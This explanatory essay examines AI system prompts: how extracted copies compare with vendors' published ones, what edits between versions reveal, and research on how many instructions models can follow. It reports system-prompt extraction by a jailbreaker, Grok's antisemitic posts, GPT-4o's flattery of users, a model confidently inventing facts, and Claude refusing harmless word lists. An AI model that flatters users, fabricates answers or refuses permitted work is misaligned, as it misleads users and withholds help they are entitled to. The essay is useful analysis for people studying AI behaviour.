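A reader can still gain some confidence in an extracted text if it contains the published prompt word for word, or if several people obtain the same wording independently. Testing the assistant's behaviour also helps. Willison tested a published example in the Fable 5.1 prompt, in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The assistant is supposed to decline to draw Sonic and offer a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent the same request and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl. The same test would work on an extracted rule if the rule is so specific that the model would be unlikely to produce the behaviour without it.

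### The text of 953,659 characters

The longest extraction so far is a text of 953,659 characters that Pliny posted in November 2026, on the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. 凤凰网 compared it with the 31,881 characters that Anthropic had published for the same model. The published version was less than 3.4 percent as long, and 凤凰网 concluded that Anthropic was hiding the rest.

However, the two texts belong to different products. According to the article, Pliny extracted the long one from Claude Code, while the published prompt is for the chat apps. The long text includes instructions that look odd for a coding tool, such as how to book a restaurant table by phone, file an expense claim and renew a prescription from a photo of the bottle, so it may come partly from a broader agent like Claude Cowork. Anthropic's archive covers neither Claude Code nor Claude Cowork, so the 3.4 percent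 doesn't measure how much of the chat prompt is missing.

The total also combines three kinds of text: about 196,000 characters of core rules on behaviour, memory and safety, about 330,000 that define 128 tools, and about 428,000 of manuals for 44 skills. Loading the whole text at the start of every conversation would take up roughly 250,000 tokens, a quarter of Fable 5.2's context window. More likely, the model opens most of the manuals only when a task requires them, and the extraction gathered them in one file.

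The same objection applies to the article's claim that Claude's prompt grew almost eightfold in less than half a year, from 120,000 characters for Fable 5. That claim may compare a chat prompt with an agent's entire library of manuals. Even so, the tool definitions alone are very long. The definition for Artifacts, a feature that displays documents and small web apps next to the chat, has 37,794 characters, more than Anthropic's whole published prompt for the model.

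Fable 5.1 offers a somewhat better comparison. 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) reports that Pliny's text for that model had more than 275,000 characters and included rules for the chat app's memory, search and Artifacts features, along with definitions of 46 tools. Anthropic's published version had about 27,000 characters. Pliny put the public share at 10 percent. In the five pairs that Patsakis and colleagues studied, the published text was 12 to 20 percent as long as the extracted one.

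### Rules of behaviour outside the published prompt

Some of the text missing from the published prompts governs how Claude treats its users, so the omissions matter to more people than developers. Willison found an example in September 2026 when he compared the published prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The Fable 5 prompt said that Claude could use a tool called `end_conversation` when a user mistreated it, and that it should give one warning first. The Fable 5.1 prompt didn't mention the tool and instead had a passage about Claude staying helpful and keeping its self-respect when a user becomes abusive.

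When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool for ending conversations, it described two situations in which it could use it, although someone reading only the public texts would conclude that Anthropic had removed this ability. If a user asks Claude to end the chat, Claude can do so after checking that the user understands this is permanent. Claude can also end a chat as a last resort when a user is persistently abusive, after several attempts to redirect the conversation and a clear warning.

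The published prompt didn't contain these rules, so Willison then asked the model where they came from. It replied that the app adds more blocks after the core prompt, depending on which features are on. The blocks it listed were the rules for ending conversations, notes on memory, tools for searching past chats, guidance on web search and citations, and instructions for creating files.

This evidence is weak because it is the model's own account, but the account is specific, and the blocks it lists match the kinds of text that others have found in extracted prompts. Willison concluded that Anthropic had left crucial portions unpublished. The rules for ending a conversation probably still exist in a block that the public doesn't see. It is unclear whether Anthropic moved them there or had kept a fuller version there all along.

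*What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) quotes an extracted section on sensitive information that bars Claude from storing a user's income, savings balances or debts in memory, but allows it to store the amount of their rent or mortgage payment and the name of their bank. People who want to know what Claude may remember about them would find this more useful than much of what Anthropic publishes, but they would have to rely on an unofficial copy and couldn't check that the wording is current.

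### Grok in July 2025

Claude's published system prompt appears to be accurate but incomplete. The events of July 2025 raised the question of whether xAI's public repository matched the prompt Grok was running.

On 8 July Grok's account on X praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. The published prompt's line on "politically incorrect" claims, which xAI deleted the next day, seemed the obvious cause. But when the company apologised on 12 July, it blamed a change to code upstream of the Grok bot on X, separate from the language model. xAI said this code had fed the bot outdated instructions for about 16 hours. They included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. They also included an instruction to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist posts.

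The instruction about offending people is the one Willison could not find in the repository's history. If xAI's account is right, the repository failed in the situation the company had set it up for two months earlier, and anyone who relied on it that week would probably have blamed the wrong line of the prompt. xAI need not have intended to deceive anyone, since a company can publish its current prompt in good faith while forgotten code adds an old one.

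xAI's account is also hard to check. It comes from the company that caused the problem, and outsiders never saw the code. The deleted line may have contributed as well, since Grok had both in its instructions if the public prompt was in use at the time. To settle such a question, an outsider would need a record of the full text that the model received when it wrote the posts, and neither a repository of prompts nor a later extraction can supply one.

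## What can changes between versions tell us about a vendor's choices?

The deletion of a line from a published prompt doesn't prove that the line caused a problem. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from Grok's prompt in July 2025, after Grok had made antisemitic posts, but three days later it blamed the posts on a different instruction.

Comparing two dated versions of a system prompt can lead to mistakes, but it is still one of the better ways for outsiders to learn what a vendor wants. Software can mark every addition and deletion in seconds. Readers can then ask whether a product decision, a fault in the model, or an event outside the company could explain each change. Their explanations are guesses, and some are much better than others.

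The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had been inaugurated in January 2025. Willison explains that without this reminder the model would say that Trump was not president, because it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election and its training data stopped too early to show that he was now in office. Anthropic removed the sentence for the next model, Opus 4.7, probably because that model's knowledge runs to January 2026. This is one of the better guesses about why a prompt changed, since it explains both the addition and the removal, and anyone can check it by asking both models who is president through the API without a system prompt.

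### A version history of Claude's prompts

Willison's public copy of Claude's system prompts makes it easy to compare versions. *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) describes the first version of this copy, from April. Claude Code split Anthropic's single page into separate files and backdated each version to the day Anthropic published it. It stored the files in Git, a program that records successive versions of a file.

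In September Willison replaced this with a fuller collection. One set of files covers each model family, so a reader can see what changed from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Another set covers each individual model and records the edits that Anthropic made without releasing a new model. Once a day a program checks for changes and sends them to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, for a summary. Luna is cheap, but Willison chose it mainly because Claude's system prompt might influence Claude's opinion of the edits.

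Luna has instructions to report new, dropped or surprising rules and to skip routine updates such as model names. It also receives both full texts, so it can check whether a passage that looks new appeared elsewhere in the old prompt. Its summary of the changes from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 has five points, on drawings, lyrics, drugs, emotional reliance and rude users. It leaves out the new rule on bullet points and the ban on certain words, the two edits that Breunig discussed first when comparing the same models. Such a summary helps readers find edits but can't show that nothing else changed.

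Anthropic sometimes marks changes itself. Its page for Opus 4.5, *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), has asterisks around the text that changed between dated versions.

All of these comparisons are limited because, for current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with search turned on, use unpublished versions. An edit in the archive may therefore be missing from the prompt a particular user gets, and a rule that seems to have disappeared may still apply in other chats.

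### Five models in 2026

The table tracks four rules across Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) and the pages for three later models. All the prompts are in English, even where the page title is not. "Reliance rule" means a paragraph that told Claude not to foster over-reliance or encourage people to keep talking to it.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Words to avoid | Bullet points | Reliance rule | Copyright section |
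|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | none | strict | no | no |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | genuinely, honestly, actually | strict | yes | no |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | none | strict | yes | no |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | loose | no | no |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | loose | no | yes |
| Opus 4.7 | 9 November | none | strict | no | no |
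| Opus 5 | 9 November | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | loose | no | no |

The last two rows matter most for interpretation. By November, Anthropic had rewritten parts of the Opus 4.7 prompt but had kept its strict rule on bullets and had not added the word ban, even though newer models had the ban and lacked the strict rule. Many of these rules evidently depend more on the model than on the date.

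### "Genuinely" and "honestly"

Opus 4.6 had instructions to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Opus 4.7 didn't, presumably because it no longer overused them, as Willison suggested at the time. Six weeks later the ban returned for Opus 4.8, with "actually" in place of "straightforward". Fable 5 had no ban. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 had the original three words again, this time with the explanation that they make Claude sound disingenuous.

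A verbal habit that is stronger in some models than in others explains this pattern well. A change in Anthropic's taste would not, since a company that disliked the words would presumably ban them everywhere. Anthropic revised the Opus 4.7 prompt for October and again for November without adding the ban. Breunig calls the rule a hot fix, a quick patch for a habit that was either hard to train away or reported too late. The habit explanation is the best supported of the five inferences discussed here, although the evidence is indirect. Counting how often each model uses "honestly" without a system prompt would settle the matter with little effort.

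By 30 October, Anthropic had gone further and told Opus 5 to write plainly, without asides between dashes, "not X, but Y" constructions or stock phrases such as "worth noting". The Opus 4.7 prompt of the same date has no such passage, so this too looks like a fix for one model's writing habits.

Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares system prompts to warning signs, which make you wonder what somebody once did. The comparison works best for very specific rules. Fable 5.1 must not address users by a name guessed from their email address or finish a job with only the word "Done." It's hard to imagine anyone writing either rule without having seen the behaviour.

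The absence of a rule doesn't show that a model lacks the fault the rule would address. In testing Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently although it was unsure, and slightly more invented facts than with Opus 4.8. Yet Fable 5.1 got a new instruction to admit ignorance instead of guessing a web address, a figure or a name, while in November Opus 5 still had only the older, more general advice to say when it is uncertain.

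### Bullet points

Anthropic was trying to stop Claude from making lists by May 2025, when the Opus 4 prompt ruled out bullets in reports, documents and explanations unless the user asked for them. Nearly the same sentence was still in the Fable 5 prompt of June 2026. The Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts allow bullets whenever the content is complex enough for them to help. The Fable 5.1 prompt makes an exception for friendly, personal or emotional chats, where formatting would feel too formal.

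Breunig thinks the old rule backfired. He considers Fable 5 and Opus 5 terrible writers because they pack short, list-like points into dense paragraphs, and he attributes this partly to a prompt that discouraged bullets without giving a reason.

This is plausible for Fable 5, but it doesn't fit the dates for Opus 5, whose published prompt had the loose rule from the start. Either an unpublished version kept the strict rule, or the style comes from somewhere else, most likely training. The edit is good evidence that Anthropic came to see a near-total ban as a mistake for its newest models, but weak evidence about why those models write as they do.

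### Song lyrics and a lawsuit

The Fable 5.1 prompt has a long new section on copyright. Claude may not reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, even a single line, and once it has refused, it must keep refusing reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. It also may not draw known characters, logos or album covers, including with code. Willison doubted the timing was a coincidence, since it had been reported days earlier that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over databases of song lyrics.

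The rule on lyrics is much older than the lawsuit, though the lawsuit may still be part of the explanation. An extracted Claude 4 prompt from May 2025 already banned quoting lyrics in any form, in its instructions for web search. In one example, a forerunner of the hedgehog banner, a parent asks for the first verse of "Let It Go" for a daughter's birthday party, and Claude offers an original poem about an ice princess. In September, Anthropic moved or copied the rule into the core prompt, where it applies without a search, and extended it to drawings.

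The lawsuit also doesn't explain the drawings. Willison guesses that Anthropic used to worry less about pictures because it has no dedicated image generator, and that Fable now draws well enough with code for the problem to matter.

Two other details make a quick reaction to the news less likely. First, the published prompts for Opus 5, which Anthropic sold alongside Fable 5.1, had no copyright section in July, on 30 October or on 9 November. A company acting on its lawyers' advice would probably protect both models, unless the rule for Opus 5 is in an unpublished layer. Second, Claude is allowed to quote lyrics and poems first published before 1929. That cutoff matched US law in 2024, but by 2026 the legal cutoff was 1931. Anthropic may have wanted a safety margin or reused older wording.

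Dates reveal less than they appear to about when or why Anthropic edited a prompt, because it tends to change prompts in batches. The prompt for a new model comes out with the model, so an edit made weeks earlier would carry the same date as one made the night before. The Opus 5 prompt's passage on helping people decide how to vote first appears in the version dated 9 November 2026, six days after the US midterm elections. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November too, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and the new Opus 4.7 prompt has the same date, so the launch explains the timing better than the election does.

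### Encouraging people to keep talking

Fable 5 had instructions not to foster over-reliance on Claude. It was not to thank people merely for reaching out, ask them to keep talking, or keep repeating that it was willing to continue. Fable 5.1 does not have these instructions. Their deletion invites more suspicion than any other edit in that version, since a company earns more from people who keep using its product. Breunig wants to see the data behind the change. He offers a charitable explanation, that the instructions made Claude end conversations abruptly, and an uncharitable one, that they reduced use.

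The deletion looks less dramatic when compared with the other prompts. The paragraph wasn't in the Opus 4.7 prompt in April, appeared in the prompts for Opus 4.8 in May and Fable 5 in June, and was missing from the Opus 5 prompt in July. The vendor therefore decided to remove it at least five weeks before Fable 5.1, and it may have lasted only a couple of months.

Anthropic also kept the rule that most directly addresses manipulation, which bars Claude from asking users to stay or trying to draw out another message when they say they are ready to stop. The same edit made the wellbeing section stricter in another respect by adding a rule that Claude must not tell anyone that self-harm works or helps, even if the person says so first.

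Another new passage in the Fable 5.1 prompt may also explain the removal. It lets Claude spread an answer over several messages and mention that it has more to add, which invites the user to continue. The old paragraph forbade such invitations, so Anthropic may have removed it to avoid a conflict. This doesn't explain the change in Opus 5, whose prompt lost the paragraph without gaining the new passage.

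Anthropic stopped giving these models an explicit instruction in the published prompt. The claim that it now wants people to talk to Claude for longer needs other evidence, such as internal targets or a measured change in how Claude ends its replies.

A nearby edit, on drugs, is easier to interpret. Anthropic instructed Fable 5 to decline guidance on doses and combinations, even for harm reduction, but still to give life-saving information. Fable 5.1 still may not give doses, but it can now refer people to three outside websites. Willison searched the other published Claude prompts and found that these were the first web addresses that don't belong to Anthropic. At least one of the sites, PsychonautWiki, publishes dose ranges. Anthropic therefore seems more concerned that Claude not be the source of dose information than that users not find it.

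### Acting before asking

In April 2026 Anthropic added a section to Opus 4.7's system prompt on when to ask questions. If a request leaves small details open, Claude should immediately make a reasonable attempt instead of questioning the user first. If a tool could supply missing information, such as the user's location or calendar, Claude should call the tool before asking. Once Claude starts a task, it should finish it. A related section told Claude to run a tool search before saying that it lacks an ability.

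The prompt names a search function and describes some tools as deferred, so the chat app had almost certainly begun to hold back those tools until Claude looked for them. The text also suggests that Anthropic wanted a more independent assistant. This inference is weaker, because the product change could account for most of the wording. An assistant that sees only some of its tools will often tell people, wrongly, that it can't do something, so it needs to be told to look for the rest.

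Later prompts favour the narrower reading. By 28 May, in the prompt for Opus 4.8, Anthropic had cut the advice about making an attempt to half a sentence on addressing ambiguous queries before asking for clarification, and had replaced it with a longer section on finding tools. The published Opus 5 and Fable prompts have neither section, although Claude surely still has tools to find. The instructions have probably moved to a layer that Anthropic doesn't publish, as the rules for ending abusive conversations seem to have done.

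### Edits to a model that stays the same

When a vendor drops a rule from the prompt for a new model, training may be the reason, because the new model may do without prompting what the old one had to be told. Training can't explain edits to the prompt of a recent Claude model that is already on sale, because these models are fixed snapshots.

By 30 October Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.7's section on acting before asking with one it had written for Opus 4.8 on finding tools. Opus 4.7 can't have learned the old section's advice in the meantime, so Anthropic must have moved the advice, judged it unnecessary or changed its mind.

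A vendor can delete a rule from a prompt without making a lasting change of policy. In the Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 prompts, Anthropic instructed Claude to express concern and offer resources when someone may be in a mental health crisis, and to avoid the kind of screening questions a clinician would use to assess risk. The rule was missing from the first Opus 5 prompt in July but was back, word for word, by October. Anthropic probably left it out of a shorter prompt, then restored it after seeing Opus 5 ask such questions, though the company has not said so.

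Comparing different models' prompts from the same date also helps. The passage on children's medicine doses is identical in the October prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, two models from different generations, which suggests a decision about the whole product rather than a quirk of one model. The same goes for a rule from the previous year that Claude need not apologise to people who insult it. Willison (2025) notes that the rule appeared in the Opus 4.5 prompt and that Anthropic also added it to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on 19 November.

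In May 2025, Claude's instructions were to respond normally to rude users and point them to the feedback button. From November, it was allowed to insist on kindness, and in June 2026, Fable 5 was allowed to end the conversation after one warning. Several edits in the same direction over a year are better evidence of a vendor's settled view than a single edit.

Very small edits can also be worth following up. In October, the prompts for both Opus models described Fable 5.1 as having extra safety measures for biology, cybersecurity and research on language models. The November versions, which describe Fable 5.2, list only biology and cybersecurity. This suggests that Anthropic dropped the measures for language model research, but confirming it would require checking the safety documents, since the evidence is only a few words in a product description.

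### Grok and ChatGPT

Comparing vendors is harder because few of the texts are official. One fair comparison is between the rules Anthropic and xAI published against a trick in which a user demands a one-word answer to a loaded political question and posts a screenshot of the result. Since April 2026, Claude has been allowed to refuse the short form, give a fuller answer and explain why. Both companies wanted to avoid embarrassing screenshots, but Anthropic's rule covers contested questions in general, while xAI's rule for Grok 4 covered only attempts to force a partisan answer.

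In July 2025 OpenAI launched a study mode, in which ChatGPT acts as a tutor, and built it largely by writing a system prompt. OpenAI hasn't published that prompt, so the evidence is an extracted text, whose general meaning is more reliable than its exact wording. In the copy that Willison quotes, OpenAI tells ChatGPT to be warm, patient and plain-spoken, to use few exclamation marks or emoji, and not to write essay-length responses. Anthropic's prompts similarly tell Claude to be warm and brief, and to avoid emoji unless the user wants them or has just used them. The two companies compete for the same users and have apparently had to restrain similar habits in their models.

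### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A prompt edit can be misleading even when outsiders spot it at once, as OpenAI's trouble with flattery in 2025 shows. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything. On the night of 27 April OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version of the model.

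OpenAI published neither prompt, but outsiders extracted copies from before and after the change. The old prompt contained instructions to adapt to the user's tone and match their "vibe". The new one contained instructions to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery. Almost anyone who had only these two texts would have blamed the line about the user's vibe.

On 2 May, OpenAI attributed the flattery to training. The update had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that ChatGPT's memory feature could sometimes make the problem worse. Automated tests and trials with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly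 off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and released the update.

The edit was a quick way to limit the damage while OpenAI replaced the model. Readers could correctly infer the symptom from it, because a vendor that adds a rule against flattery has almost certainly seen flattery, but they could learn very little about the cause. The deleted line may have made the flattery worse, but OpenAI's remedy was to withdraw the new model, which would have been unnecessary if editing the prompt had been enough.

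A few weeks later, in the last paragraph of the Claude 4 prompt, Anthropic told Claude never to open a reply by calling a question good, great or fascinating. Willison linked the rule to language models' general tendency to flatter and pointed to ChatGPT's recent trouble with it. We can't tell from the prompt whether Anthropic was reacting to that trouble, to its own tests, or to both.

### When vendors explain their edits

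Vendors seldom explain particular edits, so the explanations they do give are valuable, even though they come from an interested party. Some appear in the prompts themselves. For example, the Opus 4.8 prompt included instructions not to attribute Claude's behaviour to its system prompt, on the grounds that such remarks confuse people who can't see the text and cite hidden rules in place of Claude's real reasoning. The Opus 5 and Fable prompts omit this section without explanation.

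Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* gives the fullest account of a change between versions. Anthropic says it removed more than 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. It describes the cut as one decision about how to write for a new kind of model. A reader who treated each deleted line as an abandoned policy would instead have counted hundreds of policy changes.

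The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, as saying that the new models work better with a smaller prompt and that examples tend to constrain them. Members of the Claude Code team likewise told Willison that they no longer recommend putting examples in the system prompts of models such as Fable 5. Yet the published chat prompt for Fable 5.1 gained two worked examples, the hedgehog banner and a request to draw the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, so a vendor's general explanation doesn't predict every edit it makes. The chat app and the coding tool may need different prompts, or the copyright rule may have been too hard to convey without examples.

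In the extracted Fable prompts, some instructions became shorter and others longer. Breunig found that Anthropic had replaced a detailed scale for web searches (one search for a single fact, five to ten for deeper research) with a sentence telling Claude to use as many as the answer needs. In the same version, Anthropic lengthened the list of financial details that Claude may not store. Breunig suspects that the newer model followed the old search numbers too literally, and takes the longer list as a sign that people often bring such matters to Claude. Both guesses are reasonable, but they rest on unofficial texts.

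The size of an edit is also a poor guide to the size of a release. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) reports that when Anthropic launched Claude Code 2.0 with a new model in September 2025, the visible system prompt went from 188 lines to 169, and the tool definitions from 869 to 851. The large cut came the following year.

### Testing an explanation

The surest way to find out what an edit did is to run the model with and without it. Willison tried this on a small scale in May 2025. Two workarounds in the Claude 3.7 prompt were missing from the Claude 4 prompts. One was an instruction to count letters one by one, because models often miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". The other was an instruction to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before answering, because models tended to give the famous answer even when someone had changed the wording.

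Claude Sonnet 4 counted the Rs correctly, both in the app and through the API, so the first workaround did seem unnecessary. But it still failed the altered riddle, in which the surgeon who refuses to operate is explicitly the boy's father. It concluded that the boy must have two fathers. Willison then put the old instruction back, and the model still failed until he had prompted it several more times. Someone comparing only the two prompts would have thought the new model had solved both problems, but the second deletion more likely removed an instruction that didn't help.

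This test covered only a handful of questions on one afternoon, but it is the right kind of test, and Anthropic has run larger ones for safety. Claude Mythos 5.1, which underlies Fable 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. When Anthropic tested it on claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. The published rules therefore affect behaviour. But the test compares a whole prompt with none, so we can't tell from it what any single edit achieved.

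Opus 4.7 would allow a more precise experiment, because the model is the same under its April and October prompts, both texts are public, and anyone can send them through the API. Sending a few hundred vague requests under each prompt would show whether Claude asks more questions without the section on acting first. The result would not fully apply to the chat app, which adds tools and instructions that outsiders can't reproduce exactly.

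## How does a longer prompt change what a model does?

Running a model with and without one rule shows what that rule does, but a long system prompt contains many rules, and their effects may not simply add up. A longer prompt can also differ from a shorter one in several ways at once. Suppose a prompt has a single rule, which limits answers to 200 words. Its author could lengthen it in four ways:

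- state the same rule in three sentences instead of one, which adds tokens but no new demands
- add ten more rules for the same answer, on tone, spelling, layout and so on
- add a rule that every answer must explain its reasoning in full, which will often conflict with the word limit
- add the dates of the company's public holidays, which are irrelevant to almost every question

Additions to a prompt could do harm in several ways. Extra tokens may weaken an instruction through attention, the calculation that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. The attention weights add up to one, so added tokens can leave less weight for the instruction. Extra instructions give the model more chances to miss one. If instructions conflict, the model has to break one or put effort into working out which matters more. Irrelevant text makes the model search for the passage that applies,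 and it may use a similar one that doesn't.

### More instructions

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words, such as "accountability". Each word counted as one instruction. The test, called IFScale, is easy to score because a program only has to search the report for the exact words.

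Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at 500 instructions, including 68 percent of the required words. Like OpenAI's o3, it was almost perfect up to 150 instructions or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got steadily worse as the list grew, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined quickly. The models mostly failed by leaving words out. At 500 instructions, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 words for each one it included in the wrong form. Most of the reports stayed coherent, so a reader without the list would probably not have noticed the missing words.

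These results are now out of date for the largest models. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test in May 2026 and published the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the old models performed much as before, but the new ones included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 included about 99 percent of the words at 5,000 instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to that point, but on longer lists it often used its entire output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the 5,000 words and refused some lists outright, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of harmless words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750.

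Arize cautions that a model that can include thousands of specified words may not follow every other kind of instruction. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) set a harder test, in which models wrote a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules always set the word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. The table shows how often three of the five models obeyed every rule. Each figure is based on 160 essays.

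| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 92% | 85% |
| 20 | 75% | 83% | 59% |
| 40 | 24% | 31% | 12% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 160 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Arize and Eliav measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about current models. Arize reported the share of instructions that a model followed, while Eliav reported the share of answers with no errors. If a model follows each rule 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will follow all the rules in 90 percent of answers when there are 10 rules, 45 percent when there are 80, and less than 1 percent when there are 500. Eliav's rules were also different. Arize required words, which have to appear only once, whereas Eliav banned words, which have to stay out of every sentence, and also limited the length of the essays. Arize tested larger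 models, too.

The accumulation of small error rates across rules explains only part of the drop. Sonnet 5's score at 10 rules matches a 99.4 percent chance of obeying each rule. At that rate, it would write a perfect essay under 40 rules 77 percent of the time, but it did so 24 percent of the time. Sonnet 5 must have followed individual rules less reliably as their number grew, even though the added rules were easier than the five fixed ones.

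Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found a similar pattern in 14 models writing texts under 1 to 12 constraints. Failures on different constraints were almost independent, but as the number of constraints rose, compliance with relational constraints fell 2.4 times as fast as compliance with constraints on word choice. How hard a constraint was on its own did not predict how well it held up when others were added, which led Vasileva to suggest a general limit on capacity. In these tests, models stopped being reliable beyond five or six constraints.

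In all of these experiments, the model had to follow every instruction in a single answer. Most rules in a chat assistant's system prompt apply only in certain situations. For example, rules about self-harm or malicious code don't apply to a question about cooking pasta. A prompt with 80 rules of that kind is much easier to follow than 80 simultaneous constraints. The experiments are most relevant to rules that cover every answer, such as those on tone, length and formatting.

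Models can still fail to follow conditional rules when a prompt contains many of them. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the system prompt of a text adventure game, added up to 20 rules that each required specific text under a particular condition, and sent messages designed to trigger them. As the number of rules increased, the pass rates of all five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell towards zero, even though the rules did not conflict and the prompt was short. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did better than GPT-4o. The real prompts they had collected from two app stores contained about five testable rules each, so the hardest version of the game was well beyond typical use in early 2025.

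### Instructions that conflict

Some combinations of instructions fail because no answer could satisfy them all. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested three models on lists of up to 20 instructions drawn at random from a pool of 22. With one instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini all complied about 96 percent of the time. With 20, Claude followed 60 percent of the instructions, Gemini 43 percent and GPT-5-mini 20 percent.

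In one example, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions, including one to return valid JSON, a strict data format that programs can read. Following that instruction made four of the others impossible, including those for a section heading and a closing line that began with "Summary:". The model followed the remaining four instructions and gave no warning. A developer who checked only that the JSON was valid would have missed the unmet instructions.

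To separate the effect of conflicting instructions from the effect of having many, Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 possible pairs of instructions. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible to satisfy, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Among the other 216, about 12 percent failed significantly more often than the two instructions' separate failure rates would predict. That figure is uncertain because it falls outside its reported confidence interval of 4.6 to 11.6 percent.

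The random lists also exaggerate the collapse. A list of 20 instructions from a pool of 22 contains, on average, 12 of the 15 pairs that cannot both be followed, so no model could have come close to 100 percent. Someone who writes a system prompt by hand would avoid most of these contradictions, though probably not all. Patsakis and colleagues, for instance, used a program to find requests for both brevity and thoroughness in most of the prompts they collected.

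Vasileva attributes failures to separate errors adding up, while Anand and Chattaraj attribute them to instructions interfering with each other, but their data are more similar than these explanations suggest. In Vasileva's experiment, 87 percent of pairs of instructions showed almost no correlation. In Anand and Chattaraj's, nearly nine in ten of the pairs that could be satisfied did no worse than expected. Most instructions therefore don't interfere with each other, but a few, such as a demand for JSON, conflict with many others.

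Anand and Chattaraj also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list once, grouping related instructions, merging duplicates and noting which rule took priority when two conflicted. For lists of 8 to 20 instructions, the rewrite raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by 11 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3, but did not change Sonnet 4.6's. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model already works out this structure while reading the original list. Even after the rewrite, GPT-5-mini ignored about two thirds of the instructions in the longest lists.

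### The position of an instruction

Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested whether order matters by comparing the error rate in the last third of each list of instructions with the rate in the first third. With few instructions, there was almost no difference. The bias towards early instructions was strongest at around 150 to 200 instructions and faded above 300, because models missed instructions throughout the list. Putting the most important rules first may therefore help when a prompt has a moderately large number of instructions, but not when it has far more than the model can follow.

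Anthropic describes the opposite tendency in its earlier models, which sometimes followed instructions at the end of the context window more readily than those at the start. Both observations could be true, because Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared positions within one list, while Anthropic was describing everything the model reads, including a conversation that may be far longer than the system prompt. According to *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), long-context research has also found that models have more trouble using information from the middle of a prompt than from either end.

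The effect of an instruction's position varies among newer models. Eliav put the same block of rules in either the system prompt or the user's message. With 160 rules, putting them in the user's message raised the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed by 6.6 percentage points, lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's share by 8.7 points, and made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Anand and Chattaraj found that sorting a list of 20 instructions by category lowered Sonnet 4.6's compliance from 63 to 50 percent, while the two weaker models hardly changed. A developer who moves a rule because of someone else's experiment could easily lower compliance.

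### The same task in a longer text

Longer documents usually come with harder questions, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of length. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) addressed this by keeping the question and the relevant sentence fixed and changing only the amount of text around them. Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, at eight input lengths.

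In one task, the researchers asked models for the best writing tip from a college classmate, which appeared in a sentence hidden in a collection of essays. Accuracy fell as the researchers added text. It fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence had less in common, although the models handled the same pairs well in short inputs. The position of the sentence made no notable difference.

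Chroma distinguishes irrelevant text from distractors, which are on the right topic but don't answer the question. When the question asked for the best advice from a classmate, one distractor gave the best tip from a college professor and another gave the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

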